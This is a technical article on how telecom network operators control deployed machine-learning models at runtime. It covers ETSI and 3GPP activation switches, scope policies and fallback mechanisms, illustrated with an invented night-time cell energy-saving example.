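# Runtime control of machine-learning models in automated networks

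## Closed loops in networks and the models inside them

Runtime control of a machine-learning model is any means of changing what a deployed model does, or what people and other software do with its output, without retraining or removing the model. Telecommunications needs it because network operators, the companies that run mobile and data networks, have begun to let models help manage live equipment, in some cases with nobody checking a change before it takes effect. An operator may then need to stop the model at short notice, keep certain cases away from it, or have a person take over for a night.

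A mobile network consists of cells, each the area that one set of radio equipment serves, and a core network that connects the cells to one another and to the internet. The network operator supervises the network through software called the network management system. This software collects alarms from failing equipment and measurements of performance, such as the traffic in each cell, and it sends out configuration changes, which alter settings such as a transmitter's power. Engineers can use the alarms and measurements to choose these changes themselves, or they can write fixed rules for choosing them.

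Both methods take a good deal of staff time, even the fixed rules, and ETSI's *Enablers for Artificial Intelligence-based Network and Service Automation* (2022) gives this as the reason for bringing in AI. Complexity is another reason. *AI/ML Frameworks for smart networks and services*, a white paper from the EU-funded research partnership SNS JU, argues that static or semi-automated management can no longer guarantee the performance that sixth-generation networks will need. Network operators mostly talk about money. In GSMA Intelligence's *Network Transformation 2026*, a survey of network technology executives, 85% of operators named lower running costs as a priority aim of AI in their networks, almost three times the share that looked to AI for new services. Any runtime control that puts people back into the work therefore reduces the saving that justified the model.

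### The stages of a closed loop

Two groups write the relevant standards. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) hosts the Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM) group, which specifies how to run networks that combine equipment from different vendors with as little manual work as possible. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G, and its working group SA5 deals with their management. Documents from both groups carry ETSI's name because ETSI republishes 3GPP's specifications.

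A closed loop is software that monitors part of a network, analyses the data, decides and acts on the network, then measures the result. The ZSM group set out its anatomy in ETSI's *Closed-Loop Automation* (2021), with four stages and a shared store of data:

- **Monitoring** collects data from the equipment and from outside sources, and converts it into a form that allows comparison. It passes *information* to the analysis stage.
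- **Analysis** works out what has happened, why, or what is likely to happen next. Its product is an *insight*, for example that congestion has occurred in a certain set of equipment at a certain time and has affected a certain service.
- **Decision** turns insights into *decisions*, in the form of a workflow. It settles which actions the network needs and leaves open how to carry them out.
- **Execution** translates the actions into commands for the equipment. It can return *feedback* on what it did to the monitoring stage, which closes the loop.
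- **Knowledge** is the shared store. ETSI does not count it as a stage. Each stage can save its results there and read what the other stages, or other loops, have saved.

The division into four stages is a convention. Every loop has monitoring and execution stages, and ETSI recommends at least one more to cover analysis and decision together. A vendor may merge those two or split them further, so an engineer can step in between analysis and decision at runtime only if the product separates them.

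ETSI also gives every stage, and the store, a connection through which other loops, other management systems and human operators can start or stop a process, change a stage's settings, read its status, or approve or reject what the loop recommends. By 2021, ETSI had therefore described much of what runtime control needs, though for the stages of a loop and not specifically for models. It recommended this control but did not require it. ETSI wrote that the framework "should" support control of a loop while it runs, for example through pause points, whereas standards use "shall" for requirements.

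### Open loops, closed loops and who gives the orders

3GPP describes the same machinery in terms of its interfaces. The basic unit of its management architecture, in the edition that ETSI (2026) published, is the management service, a set of network-management capabilities that one party (the producer) offers to another (the consumer) through a standard interface. One piece of software can play both roles. If an operator's energy-management system starts a closed loop, the system is the consumer and the software that runs the loop is the producer.

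*Management services for communication service assurance* (ETSI, 2024), a 3GPP specification on service quality, distinguishes open from closed control loops. In an open control loop, a human operator or another management system intervenes in one or more of the steps. Typically the software collects and analyses the data and a person chooses the action, so the loop's speed depends on how quickly that person responds. In a closed control loop, nobody intervenes in the steps. The human operator sets the loop's goals and policies, receives status reports, and must be told when the loop can no longer adjust within its limits. The human operator may then convert it into an open loop and take over the decisions.

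A newer 3GPP text, ETSI's *Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025), formally defines a closed control loop as one that runs without any intervention from a human operator or another management entity, "other than possibly the initial configuration". It describes such loops as "taking control away from operators", but still allows a fair amount of supervision. A consumer can set conditions under which the loop may act, such as a minimum confidence in a decision, and can ask for a notification in place of the action when a condition isn't met. A consumer can also grade the loop's actions afterwards or ask the loop to revoke one. 3GPP states that such feedback does not break the loop, because the loop never waits for it.

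The ZSM group uses "closed" more broadly than 3GPP does. Its closed loops may include a human operator who approves or rejects actions, but a loop that waits for such approval is open by 3GPP's definition. The difference matters because several runtime controls work by opening a closed loop, either temporarily or for some of its cases.

A consumer's access to the inside of a loop depends on how the vendor built it. 3GPP distinguishes open-box loops, which a consumer can assemble from separate management functions, from closed-box loops, whose parts the vendor has joined in advance. The consumer of a closed-box loop sees only the outer interface. It can give the loop a goal or deactivate it, but it has no standard way to reach a model inside. The service-quality specification from ETSI and 3GPP has a related gap. It does not define the analytics outcomes that the analysis step passes to the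 decision step, or the services that link decision to execution. Anyone who wants to intercept a model's output at those points must rely on another specification or on the vendor.

### Models in the loop and the ETSI requirement

Yao, Al-kanani and Mwanje, who contribute to SA5, have written an account of the group's work on AI. They explain that models in a 5G system can run in the management system, the core network and the radio network. They divide a model's life into training, an optional trial in an emulated network, deployment, and inference, which means running the trained model on new data to get an output such as a forecast or a proposed action. Runtime control belongs to the inference phase. The controls they list include turning all or part of an inference function (3GPP's name for the software that runs one or more models) on or off, immediately or on a schedule, and restricting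 the range of values that the model may output.

ETSI's broader requirement comes from a scenario about anomalies. ETSI uses "anomaly" to mean anything that departs markedly from the network's normal behavior or from what its operator allows. This includes events that aren't faults, such as New Year's Eve traffic, which the network may carry without trouble. The scenario has models at almost every stage of a closed loop. One selects data sources for monitoring, another detects the anomaly, and others look for its cause, choose a remedy, or resolve conflicts between remedies. A false alarm early in the loop can lead to an unwanted change to the network.

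ETSI lists six difficulties with using models this way. They include telling whether a model's results are conclusive, noticing drift (a change in the live data, relative to the training data, that can make a model less accurate), and explaining a result afterwards. The fifth is the need to control the models so that the flow of the loop "can be diverted based on operational needs". ETSI derives requirement 3 of clause A.4.4 from this difficulty. The requirement is worded with "shall", so the ZSM framework must provide some means of controlling the models inside a closed loop. That control may be used because of changing operational requirements or what ETSI calls the model's reality, roughly the conditions and data that the model meets.

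What sort is another matter. The familiar list of controls appears only in a note under the requirement, as examples of what "may be enabled":

- activation and deactivation of the model
- pause and restart of the analysis
- scheduling of the analysis in a particular time window
- filtering, so that specific samples of data bypass the analysis
- diversion of the analysis to a human operator or to another application

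The list is a note of examples ending in "etc." and does not define an interface. It does not specify a message that a consumer could send to pause a model, who may send one, how quickly the model must respond, or what should happen to work already under way. Two vendors could therefore both meet requirement 3 without having any controls in common.

Only activation and deactivation apply to the model itself, while the other four examples concern "analysis". That suits anomaly detection, where the model interprets data. The requirement covers any model in a closed loop, including one that also chooses the action, but the examples fit that kind of model less well. "Diversion of analysis" could mean sending the raw case to a person instead of the model, or sending a person the model's finished answer. The two readings give whoever is on duty different jobs.

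### A model that switches cells off at night

Energy saving is an example of these controls at work where the model does choose the action. Radio equipment draws much the same power whether a cell is busy or nearly empty, and the radio network is the largest energy user for most operators, according to *Energy Implications of AI for Mobile Operators* (2026), a report from the industry's trade association, GSMA. It puts energy at up to 15–30% of the cost of running a network. Fierce Network's *Telcos find AI’s next big use case* (2026) cites estimates of 4–20%, apparently as a share of all operating costs. On either figure, a cell that serves almost nobody at three in the morning is an obvious one to switch off. Many operators already do this with timers, but a model can do it more precisely because it can forecast the traffic in each cell and respond when a night is unusual.

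Suppose a network operator uses such a model for 120 cells in one city between midnight and 06:00. (All figures in this example are invented.) Every 15 minutes, the monitoring stage delivers traffic measurements. The model forecasts demand in each cell for the next 15 minutes and proposes an on or off state for the cell, with a confidence score. It therefore covers the analysis and most of the decision. The loop gathers the proposals into an action plan, which lists the changes to make, and the execution stage sends the commands. There are 24 rounds over the night, with 2,880 decisions about single cells.

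The model is there to reduce the network operator's power bill by switching off empty cells. If it leaves an empty cell on, the operator wastes a little electricity. But if it switches off a cell that people need, users who had no say in the matter lose coverage, and one of them may be trying to call an ambulance.

Models of this kind are in live use but not yet routine. From its interviews, GSMA concluded that most operators are at the second of four levels on its AI maturity scale, with successful pilots, typically saving 5–15%, that they struggle to extend across the network. Some deployments are larger. One supplier described a system that predicts when cells can save energy and has cut power use by about 6% across 2,400 sites in Europe. In Indonesia, Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison has a nationwide system from Nokia that idles radios when demand is low. The savings are the companies' own figures.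 In June 2026 Jan Hofmeyr, who heads the telecoms business at Amazon's cloud company AWS, told Fierce Network that using AI for energy management was still "in its infancy". One operator GSMA interviewed said further growth depends on whether engineering teams can trust the model's changes, which it thought would require guardrails and a way to roll changes back.

Each of ETSI's example controls has a natural place in the night-time loop.

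| Control | Where it acts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and deactivation | The inference function that runs the model | An engineer disables the model at 02:00. Measurements keep arriving, but the model makes no new proposals. |
| Pause and restart | A set point in the flow, here just before execution | The loop holds the 02:15 action plan until an authorised person lets it continue or stops it. |
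| Scheduling | The start of inference | The model may run only between midnight and 06:00. |
| Filtering and bypass | Between monitoring and the model | On a concert night, data from four cells beside the stadium skip the model, and a fixed rule keeps those cells on. |
| Diversion | Between the model and execution | Any proposal to switch off the cell that serves a hospital goes to a human operator. |

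A control's position in the loop determines what the person using it has to know. Scheduling and bypass take effect before the model produces any output, so someone must work out in advance which hours or cells are risky. If nobody enters a concert in the calendar, these controls give no protection during it. Pausing before execution or diverting the output lets a person review what the model proposes, but they have less than 15 minutes before new measurements make the proposal out of date.

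Deactivation requires the least knowledge, because an engineer can use it on suspicion alone. But it only prevents new proposals. If the model had 40 cells switched off at 01:45 and the engineer deactivates it at 02:00, those cells stay off until another command turns them on, and ETSI's list includes no control that would send that command.

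## Activating and deactivating a model

Activation and deactivation come first on ETSI's list of example controls, and 3GPP has made them an on/off setting that a network operator's system can read and change. 3GPP describes this setting in TS 28.105, its specification for managing machine-learning models, which ETSI republished as *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). This edition belongs to Release 19, one of the numbered sets in which 3GPP issues its specifications.

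### What activation means

ETSI defines activation as "a process of enabling the inference capability of an AI/ML inference function", and deactivation as disabling that capability. A deactivated inference function keeps its models but does not run them. Three other operations are easy to confuse with these two:

- **Deployment** makes a trained model available for use in its target environment, such as the live network.
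- **Loading** is the part of deployment that makes the model available to a particular inference function. 3GPP leaves the method to the vendor.
- **Deletion** removes the record that represents the model in the management system. A consumer can ask the producer to do this.

Deactivating a model is easier to reverse than deleting it. If an engineer deactivates the energy-saving model at 02:00 and finds at 02:10 that the alarm was false, the engineer can reactivate it by changing one value. If the model had been deleted, someone would have to load it again.

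Loading a model can also activate it. The switch belongs to the inference function, so a model loaded into an active function cannot be kept inactive separately. The producer may load a model without a specific request if the consumer has set a policy for this, with performance thresholds and perhaps permitted times. A network operator that wants to examine a new model before it affects any cells should therefore deactivate the function before loading.

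### Four things that can be off

An instruction to "switch the model off" could refer to one model, the inference function that runs it, a single kind of action, or the whole loop. In the earlier example, the energy-saving model has 40 of the 120 cells off by 01:45. The same inference function also runs a load-balancing model, which moves phones from crowded cells to quieter ones. At 02:00 an engineer intervenes.

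| Switched off | Still running | The network after 02:00 |
|---|---|---|
| The energy-saving model | The load-balancing model and the rest of the loop | The 40 cells stay off. Load balancing spreads the phones over the other 80. |
| The inference function | Monitoring and execution | The 40 cells stay off. Nothing spreads the phones, so some of the 80 cells may become crowded. |
| The action "switch a cell off" | Both models and every stage of the loop | No more cells go off. The model can switch the 40 back on as traffic returns. |
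| The whole loop | Systems outside the loop | The 40 cells stay off. The loop neither measures traffic nor sends commands. |

Disabling the one action is the mildest of the four options, but it is the best one if the engineer is worried about lost coverage, because it is the only one that leaves the loop able to switch cells back on. It is a poor choice if the engineer distrusts the forecasts, because a model that underestimates traffic will also be late in switching cells on.

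ETSI's 2021 specification on closed-loop automation lets a consumer disable an action or allow it only under a condition. The network operator could, for example, let the loop switch a cell off only while a neighbouring cell covers the same streets. TS 28.105 describes a similar control, in which a consumer may set the allowed range of a model's output. But none of the attributes that ETSI defines there for an inference function holds such a range, so a vendor would have to add an attribute for it.

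In its account of loading, TS 28.105 calls for each loaded model to be manageable individually, so that a consumer can activate or deactivate models one at a time or together. However, the record that represents a model has no attribute for activating or deactivating it. Only the inference function has one, and the consumer cannot change that function's list of models. An engineer who wants to stop using the energy-saving model in the example must therefore stop load balancing as well, request the model's deletion, or use a vendor-specific control. The simplest remedy is for the vendor to put each model in a separate inference function, which 3GPP permits, but the network operator has to ask for this when it buys the system.

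### The 3GPP switch, step by step

The switch is an attribute called activationStatus. It works as follows:

1. The producer creates a record for the inference function, or the record comes pre-installed. A consumer cannot create one.
2. The record contains activationStatus, which has two possible values, ACTIVATED and DEACTIVATED.
3. An authorised consumer, such as the network operator's energy-management system, reads the value and writes the other one.
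4. The producer enables or disables inference accordingly. It may also notify other systems that have subscribed to such changes.

Any producer that offers this record must include activationStatus, but 3GPP sets no default value. A newly created function could start in either state, so the network operator needs to check which. Support for the notifications is optional, so a consumer may have to read the value again to learn whether someone else has changed it.

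The 02:00 command may arrive when the function has processed only 70 of the 120 cells, a situation the two values cannot describe. ETSI does not specify whether the function then finishes the round, discards the 70 results or passes them on. 3GPP was more careful with loading, whose status can be running, cancelling, suspended, finished or cancelled. An engineer can therefore see when loading is being cancelled, but has no standard way to see when a model making decisions about live cells is being deactivated.

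A model may also have more than one switch. In 3GPP's energy-saving use case, the inference function sits in the base station, the site equipment that runs one or more cells. If each base station in the example runs four cells, the city has 30 inference functions, and deactivating the model means changing 30 values. If two of those changes failed, eight cells would remain under the model's control while the engineer believed it was off.

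### Activation by policy

A consumer can also give the producer a policy and let the producer activate and deactivate the model. For energy saving, ETSI describes both a consumer that monitors the network's performance and decides when to activate or deactivate inference, and a producer that activates or deactivates it according to the consumer's policy. In 3GPP's data format, a policy consists of a list of thresholds for performance measurements and a scope that specifies where or when the model may run.

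With a policy in place, the producer can respond to a problem at night without anyone being woken. If failed connection attempts rise above a limit, it can deactivate the function within one measurement period. An engineer handling several alarms might not act that quickly.

The two routes can conflict, however. Suppose an engineer deactivates the function at 02:00 because of complaints from one street. At 02:15 the city-wide measurements are still within the policy's thresholds, so under the policy the model should be active. ETSI sets no order of precedence between the engineer's command and the policy, and activationStatus does not record who changed it or why. Unless the vendor has resolved this, an engineer who wants the model to stay off should also suspend or change the policy.

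### Widening from five cells to 120

The scope is an ordered list that lets a network operator introduce a model gradually. The producer activates inference for the first entry and extends it to the next if the policy's conditions hold. The entries can be network objects (such as cells), geographical areas, or time windows, which relate to scheduling. All entries in a scope must be of the same kind.

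Each entry in a list of objects names one object, so a list of 120 cells would grow one cell at a time. Areas suit larger steps. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the network operator draws four areas on the map and ranks them by risk. With 24 rounds a night, each cell accounts for 168 decisions a week.

| Area added | Cells in scope | Decisions per week | Condition for adding the next area |
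|---|---|---|---|
| Office district | 5 | 840 | For seven nights, no more than 0.5% of connection attempts fail in these cells and their neighbours |
| Nearest suburb | 20 | 3,360 | The same, and the cells use at least 5% less energy than under the old timer |
| Other suburbs | 60 | 10,080 | Both of these, over seven nights that include a public holiday |
| City centre, with the hospital and the stadium | 120 | 20,160 | None, as the scope is complete |

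A first week without errors is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If one decision in 1,000 wrongly switches off a cell that people need, and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no error in the 840 decisions of a week with five cells is 0.999^840, or about 43%. With 20 cells, a week has 3,360 decisions and the chance falls to about 3.5%. In all 120 cells, the same model would average almost three such errors a night. The 20-cell stage is therefore much more likely to reveal the problem than the five-cell stage, and a network operator that went straight from five cells to 120 after one good week would have little evidence that the model was safe. Real errors also tend to cluster, because one unusual event affects several neighbouring cells at once, and this makes a week without errors even less informative.

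An office district is a sensible place to start using the model because hardly anyone is there at night, but for the same reason, starting there gives little evidence of how the model will perform in a city centre. A phone with no coverage makes no connection attempt that the network can count, so the worst errors may not raise the failure rate. The network operator would do well to monitor complaints too, and to look for traffic that disappears when a cell is switched off instead of moving to neighbouring cells.

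3GPP's policy format cannot express all of this plan. It has one list of thresholds for the entire scope and no field that ties a threshold to a step. To change the conditions between steps, the network operator's system would have to rewrite the policy each time. The system could instead widen the scope directly, without using the policy, since an authorised consumer can change the scope at any time.

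ETSI describes how to extend the scope of a model but not how to reduce it. If failures rise once the model covers 60 cells, a producer might stop extending the scope, return to 20 cells or deactivate the function, and any of these would be consistent with the text. The network operator needs to know which response its vendor has built.

### An error in the scope attribute

The scope had a more basic defect in the version of October 2025. Every attribute has a type, which fixes the form of the data it holds. The scope was listed among the inference function's attributes, and its name and description fitted a plain list of cells, areas or time windows. But its formal definition gave it the type of a complete policy, which contains thresholds and a scope of its own. In November 2025 the equipment vendor Huawei pointed this out in a change request, a company's proposal to amend a 3GPP specification.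 The request, *Rel-19 CR TS 28.105 Fix wrong attribute type and clarify scope* (2025), asked 3GPP to correct the type in both the text and the machine-readable file from which developers build the interface.

The error matters to anyone who connects products from two vendors. A consumer built to the description would send a list of cells, but a producer built to the formal definition would be designed to receive a policy and might reject the message. Gradual widening would then fail even though both products follow the specification.

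3GPP has probably made the correction. Nokia's *Use case ambiguities and descriptions* (2026), a February draft against version 19.4.0, shows the scope with the right type. However, Nokia seems to have reused Huawei's file, so its table may reflect the proposal rather than the adopted text. *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19* (ruiyue, 2026) has since updated the interface file to version 19.5.0. Until a network operator has checked which versions its vendors use, testing the scope between the two products is safer than assuming it works.

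The correction also removes the inference function's place for activation thresholds, because it replaces the misplaced policy that could hold them with a list of locations. The description still refers to a policy on the producer that triggers each extension, but none of the attributes that 3GPP defines for the inference function would then hold that policy's conditions.

### AI functions in phones

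Phones can run models too, for example to predict which of a base station's directional beams will give the best signal. 3GPP covers these models in its radio specifications rather than in TS 28.105, because the base station has to control them over the radio link, in coordination with the rest of the connection.

3GPP developed the approach in its Release 18 study of AI on the radio interface and took up the first uses, including beam prediction, in Release 19. In the study's main scheme, the network activates, deactivates or switches a *functionality*, such as beam prediction under a certain configuration, and can return the phone to the conventional method. The network does not need information about which model provides the functionality, and the phone may change models by itself. The study also described another scheme, in which the network identifies individual models and switches between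 them.

Control by functionality thus roughly corresponds to activationStatus, which also acts on the function and not on the models inside it. It suits phones because their makers do not want to register every model with every network operator. When an operator sees poor predictions from one type of phone, it can turn off beam prediction for those phones, but it may be unable to tell whether a new model caused the problem.

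### When the model is off but its settings remain

Deactivation can leave a network running on the model's last decisions. TS 28.105 recommends deactivating the inference function as one response to a model that performs badly, and describes this as "reverting to running of the network without ML based optimizations". However, deactivation only prevents new optimisations, so the 40 cells that the model switched off stay off.

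At first this may do no harm, because the settings suited the traffic at 01:45, but they become less suitable as the night goes on. When the first commuters set out at 05:15, an active model would have detected the growing demand and switched cells back on. The engineer has deactivated the one part of the system that was going to do this. Unless something else switches the cells back on, service that morning could be worse than if the engineer had left the model active.

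Leftover settings can also mislead an engineer looking for the cause of a fault. The engineer might deactivate the model to see whether the complaints stop. If one of the 40 cells is causing the complaints, they will continue, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the model was not involved. To make the test valid, the engineer has to reverse the model's settings as well as stop the model. The settings also have to be reversed when someone removes a cell from the model's scope, because a cell that is off at that moment stays off.

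A producer could reverse the settings automatically on deactivation, but this is not always right. For energy saving, the safe state is clearly to have the cells on. Load balancing, however, changes the signal levels at which phones move from one cell to another, and by 02:00 other loops or engineers may have adjusted neighbouring cells to fit. Restoring the values from midnight could then cause a new problem, and midnight may not be the right moment to return to. This is a good reason for 3GPP not to build one rule into activationStatus, though it could have required each vendor to state what its product does.

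ETSI requires producers to let an authorised consumer see the model's output and the actions that followed from it. The standard inference report gives each output with its time, and can list the equipment that the output may affect. An engineer working from this report still has to compare it with the present state of the cells, because a person or another control loop may have changed some of them since.

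The order of the steps matters too. In the example, the engineer could first disable the action "switch a cell off", so that no more cells go dark. The engineer would then send a command to switch on the cells listed in the report, a few at a time, while the loop is still measuring traffic. The last step would be to deactivate the inference function and hand the cells to whatever fallback the network operator has prepared. This takes longer than changing one value, and in an emergency the engineer may have to deactivate the function first and deal with the 40 cells afterwards.

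## Fallback when a model is switched off

A fallback is the other model, fixed rule or manual procedure that takes over when a network operator switches a model off or stops trusting it. Deactivating a model stops its useful work as well as its mistakes. If the energy-saving model wrongly keeps three of the 120 cells off and its fallback would wrongly keep ten off, deactivating the model makes coverage worse.

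### Choosing a replacement

Network operators have five main kinds of fallback to choose from.

| Fallback | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | Last month's version takes over the 120 cells | It learned from older data |
| Simpler model | A forecast based on average traffic at the same hour over the past four weeks | It usually needs the same measurements as the main model |
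| Fixed rule | The old timer, or a rule that keeps every cell on | A timer cannot react to an unusual night, and keeping every cell on gives up the whole saving |
| Last good configuration | Every cell returns to the state it had when service was last good | The right state depends on the hour |
| Manual work | An engineer decides which cells to switch off | 120 cells every 15 minutes leave 7.5 seconds per decision |

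The best fallback depends on what went wrong. After a faulty update, the earlier version is the obvious replacement. In TS 28.105, ETSI recommends that producers register each trained model with its version and intended environment, partly so that a consumer can recall the most suitable version when conditions suddenly change. But if the traffic has changed, perhaps because a new railway station has opened, last month's version reflects the new pattern even less than the current one does. If the measurements have stopped arriving, neither version is useful, but a timer still works.

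Restoring the last good configuration suits settings that engineers rarely change, such as antenna tilt. It works poorly for energy saving, because the right choice of which cells to keep on at 03:00 will be wrong by 07:00. Manual control doesn't scale either. An engineer with 7.5 seconds per cell would soon stop deciding cell by cell and switch everything on, in effect applying a fixed rule chosen under pressure.

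The most dependable fallback for energy saving is to keep every cell on, because this requires no forecast or measurements. Load balancing has no such safe state, so its fallback needs more thought.

### ETSI's fallback service

ETSI's 2022 specification on AI requires the ZSM framework to support a fallback mechanism between trustworthy AI, non-trustworthy AI and solutions without AI, "to ensure safety". For this purpose it defines an ML fallback management service with two capabilities:

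- **Managing the fallback configuration.** A consumer can create, read, update, delete and list pairs, each of which links a condition to a fallback action.
- **Triggering the fallback.** The service starts the action that the stored configuration prescribes.

A product that offers the service must provide both. The condition is some degradation, either in the model's performance or in the trustworthiness of the model or its data, which ETSI measures by qualities such as robustness and fairness. A separate ZSM capability detects the condition. The action can bring in another model or a solution without machine learning. For the energy-saving model, the network operator might store three pairs (with invented thresholds):

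| Condition | Fallback action |
|---|---|
| No measurements from a cell for two rounds | Switch that cell on and keep it on |
| Forecast error above 20% in three rounds in a row | Deactivate the model and start the timer |
| Forecast error above 15% within a week of an update | Load the previous version |

Storing pairs lets people choose the fallback in advance, when they have time to think. The engineer on duty, or the software, then only has to trigger it. ETSI also suggests defining fallbacks for periods of known risk, such as when a model that learns by trial and error is exploring in a live network.

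ETSI does not specify which of the pairs above takes precedence when two apply, as happens if the forecast error reaches 25% for three rounds on the day after an update. It also does not specify whether the fallback should first switch on the cells that the model left off, or when the model may be switched back on. The network operator can resolve the first point by writing conditions that do not overlap, but needs the vendor's help with the other two.

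### How 3GPP treats underperforming models

3GPP's TS 28.105 leaves the fallback decision to the network operator. ETSI's edition suggests either deactivating a model that performs badly or replacing it with an earlier one that performed better, in both cases without interrupting service. It does not specify how to choose between these options or what should run the network in place of a deactivated model.

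AT&T, the American network operator, brought this use case to 3GPP in August 2024, with a requirement that the management system recommend remedial actions when a model harms the network. According to 3GPP's *Breakout Notes for 6.19.1 AIML* (2024), the vendor Ericsson asked for the word "should" in that requirement, arguing that a recommendation is not always possible. The weakened requirement appeared that October in a draft of 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML) management Phase 2* (2024), but it is missing from the corresponding clause of TS 28.105 a year later. Another requirement was also softened between the draft and the specification, from a way to identify a model "that caused" a degradation to a way to identify models "that may cause" one.

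At the same meeting, Nokia's *Rel-19 pCR TR28.858 Add use case and requirements for ML fallback management* (2024) separately proposed that a consumer should be able to deactivate inference, or limit it to fewer cells or a smaller area, if network performance falls or the model consumes more energy than its benefits justify. The reason given was that it is hard to know how much a model will help a particular network before using it there. By October the study had renamed this "remedial action management" and added retraining to the options. The new name was more accurate because the proposal covered withdrawing a model but not what would replace it.

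In November, Nokia's *Rel-19 pCR TR 28.858 Add evaluation for remedial action management* (2024) judged the solution feasible. A consumer would reduce the model's scope either directly or through a policy that the producer applies automatically. Setting the scope to an empty list would deactivate the model completely, which is risky because a developer could easily take an empty list to mean "no restrictions". As of October 2025, TS 28.105 did not include the proposed wording on reducing the scope.

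### Signs that a model is failing

One of the two common triggers for a fallback is a drift detector, which compares live data with the training data. For example, it might compare each cell's traffic between 02:00 and 03:00 over the past two weeks with the same hour in the training data, and raise an alarm if the averages or the spread differ too much. It can give an early warning because it doesn't have to wait for the model to make a mistake. However, some drift is harmless, and the detector can miss a software fault that makes the model fail on familiar data. ETSI recommends retraining when drift appears, and a fallback can take over while the model is retrained.

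A performance threshold applies directly to the model's errors. The network operator can compare each of the energy-saving model's forecasts with the traffic measured 15 minutes later. ETSI TS 28.105 describes this kind of periodic evaluation and lets the operator set the period. Each model's record can also point to a list of performance thresholds, though 3GPP provides these for deciding when to retrain, not when to fall back.

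The comparison shows this model's forecast errors in the cells it left on but misses most of them in the cells it switched off, because nobody can measure the traffic those cells would have carried. Errors in the switched-off cells are the ones that leave people without coverage.

Network operators can also monitor the quality of service, but the model may not be the cause of a drop in quality. A storm may have cut the power to a site, or another control loop may have changed the neighbouring cells. Deactivating a working model during such an event could make service worse, especially if the fallback is a timer that switches cells off regardless of network conditions.

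What matters is whether something else would have done better in the same conditions. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, build their method on this difference, which they call regret:

regret = best score achievable in the given conditions − score of the controller

Regret is large when the controller scores badly where a simple rule would have done well. It is small when a link fails and every method scores badly, in which case the controller is not to blame. In a laboratory, researchers can test both methods by replaying the same conditions. The operator of a live network can't do this, but can let the old timer control, say, 12 of the 120 cells every night. If failed connections rise only in the cells the model controls, the model is the most likely cause. An equal rise in both groups probably has a cause outside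 the model. The groups need to be some distance apart, because switching off a cell moves its traffic to neighbouring cells.

3GPP's 2024 study suggested that each inference report list the harm that acting on the model's output might do, with the place, time and measurements affected. An engineer could then check a later fault against the list. 3GPP limited the proposal to models that analyse management data, and the list would help only with harm that somebody had foreseen.

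### False alarms and repeated switching

Whatever the threshold, a sound model will sometimes cross it by chance. Suppose a test checks the load-balancing model every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. If the test has a 1% false-alarm rate, it produces 0.96 false alarms a day on average, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.99^96, or about 62%. A network operator that falls back on every alarm, and reactivates the model afterwards, would therefore switch off a sound model about once a day.

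The usual remedy is to wait for several breaches in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that three particular tests in a row all give false alarms is 0.01^3, or one in a million. At 96 tests a day, that happens about once in 29 years. Waiting for the third breach delays the reaction to a real fault by 30 minutes. In that time, the energy-saving model runs two more rounds and makes 240 more decisions about single cells.

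Both halves of this calculation are too optimistic. False alarms tend to come in groups, because a concert that disrupts the forecasts at 22:00 is usually still doing so at 22:15. If 1% of tests give a false alarm overall, but each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur about once every eight days. A test may also miss a real fault in some rounds. If it detects the fault only 80% of the time, three successive breaches take 4.8 tests on average, compared with 1.25 for a single breach, which adds about 53 minutes of delay. A sensible compromise is to require three breaches for a moderate error and only one for a severe error.

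A model should have to meet a stricter condition to be reactivated than to stay active. If the network operator deactivates a model when its forecast error exceeds 20% and reactivates it as soon as the error falls below 20%, an error that wavers between 19% and 21% could change the controller every few rounds. Each change may move phones between cells, and the two controllers may repeatedly undo each other's settings. A stricter condition for reactivation, such as an error below 12% for eight rounds (two hours), prevents this. While the error is between 12% and 20%, the current controller stays in use.

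A deactivated inference function makes no forecasts, so the network operator cannot tell whether its errors have fallen. To find out, the operator has to keep the model running without acting on its output. ETSI allows a consumer not to act on an output, for instance because of low confidence in it. In this form of fallback, the function stays activated and only control of the cells changes.

### Experiments on handing over to a default policy

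Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) studied the choice of trigger in video streaming in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds, and a controller picks the picture quality of each one. If it picks too high a quality, playback stalls while the next chunk downloads. The researchers gave Pensieve, a controller that had learned by trial and error, a simple default called Buffer-Based to fall back on. They scored playback by adding up the picture quality and subtracting penalties for stalls and for abrupt changes in quality.

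They used six sets of network data: mobile measurements from Norway and Belgium, and four artificial sets. Training on one set and testing on another gave 30 mismatched pairs, and training and testing on the same set gave six matched ones. They compared three warning signals:

- **Unfamiliar conditions.** A detector checked whether recent network speeds resembled the training data. After three alarms in a row, Buffer-Based took over.
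- **Disagreement about actions.** Five copies of the controller, trained from different random starting points, each proposed an action, and the signal measured how far their proposals diverged.
- **Disagreement about prospects.** Five networks each estimated how well the video would go from that point on, and the signal measured how far the estimates diverged.

The researchers adjusted the thresholds so that all three versions with a fallback scored the same on matched data, to make the comparison on mismatched data fair. In the matched tests, Pensieve always beat Buffer-Based, and the versions with a fallback scored between the two. They scored lower than plain Pensieve because false alarms triggered the fallback. In the mismatched tests, Pensieve usually lost to Buffer-Based and sometimes did worse than picking the quality at random. All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median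 and worst scores.

When disagreement about actions was the signal, the average score on mismatched data was below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that training produces several good but different controllers, which disagree even on familiar data, so the threshold has to be set too high to catch real trouble. The detector of unfamiliar conditions had the best average score and the best worst-case score. It was also the quickest to train, taking under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each extra copy of the controller. This gives network operators some evidence in favour of plain drift detection, although it comes from one application and one default.

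By 2026, researchers more often corrected single decisions than handed over control completely. Hè and colleagues searched for realistic conditions in which three learned controllers fell furthest behind their benchmarks, which were mainly established rules. The controllers were Pensieve, Sage (which sets the sending rate of internet traffic) and Park (which assigns jobs to servers). In the worst conditions found, they lost 43–64% of the achievable performance. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a widely used conventional method.

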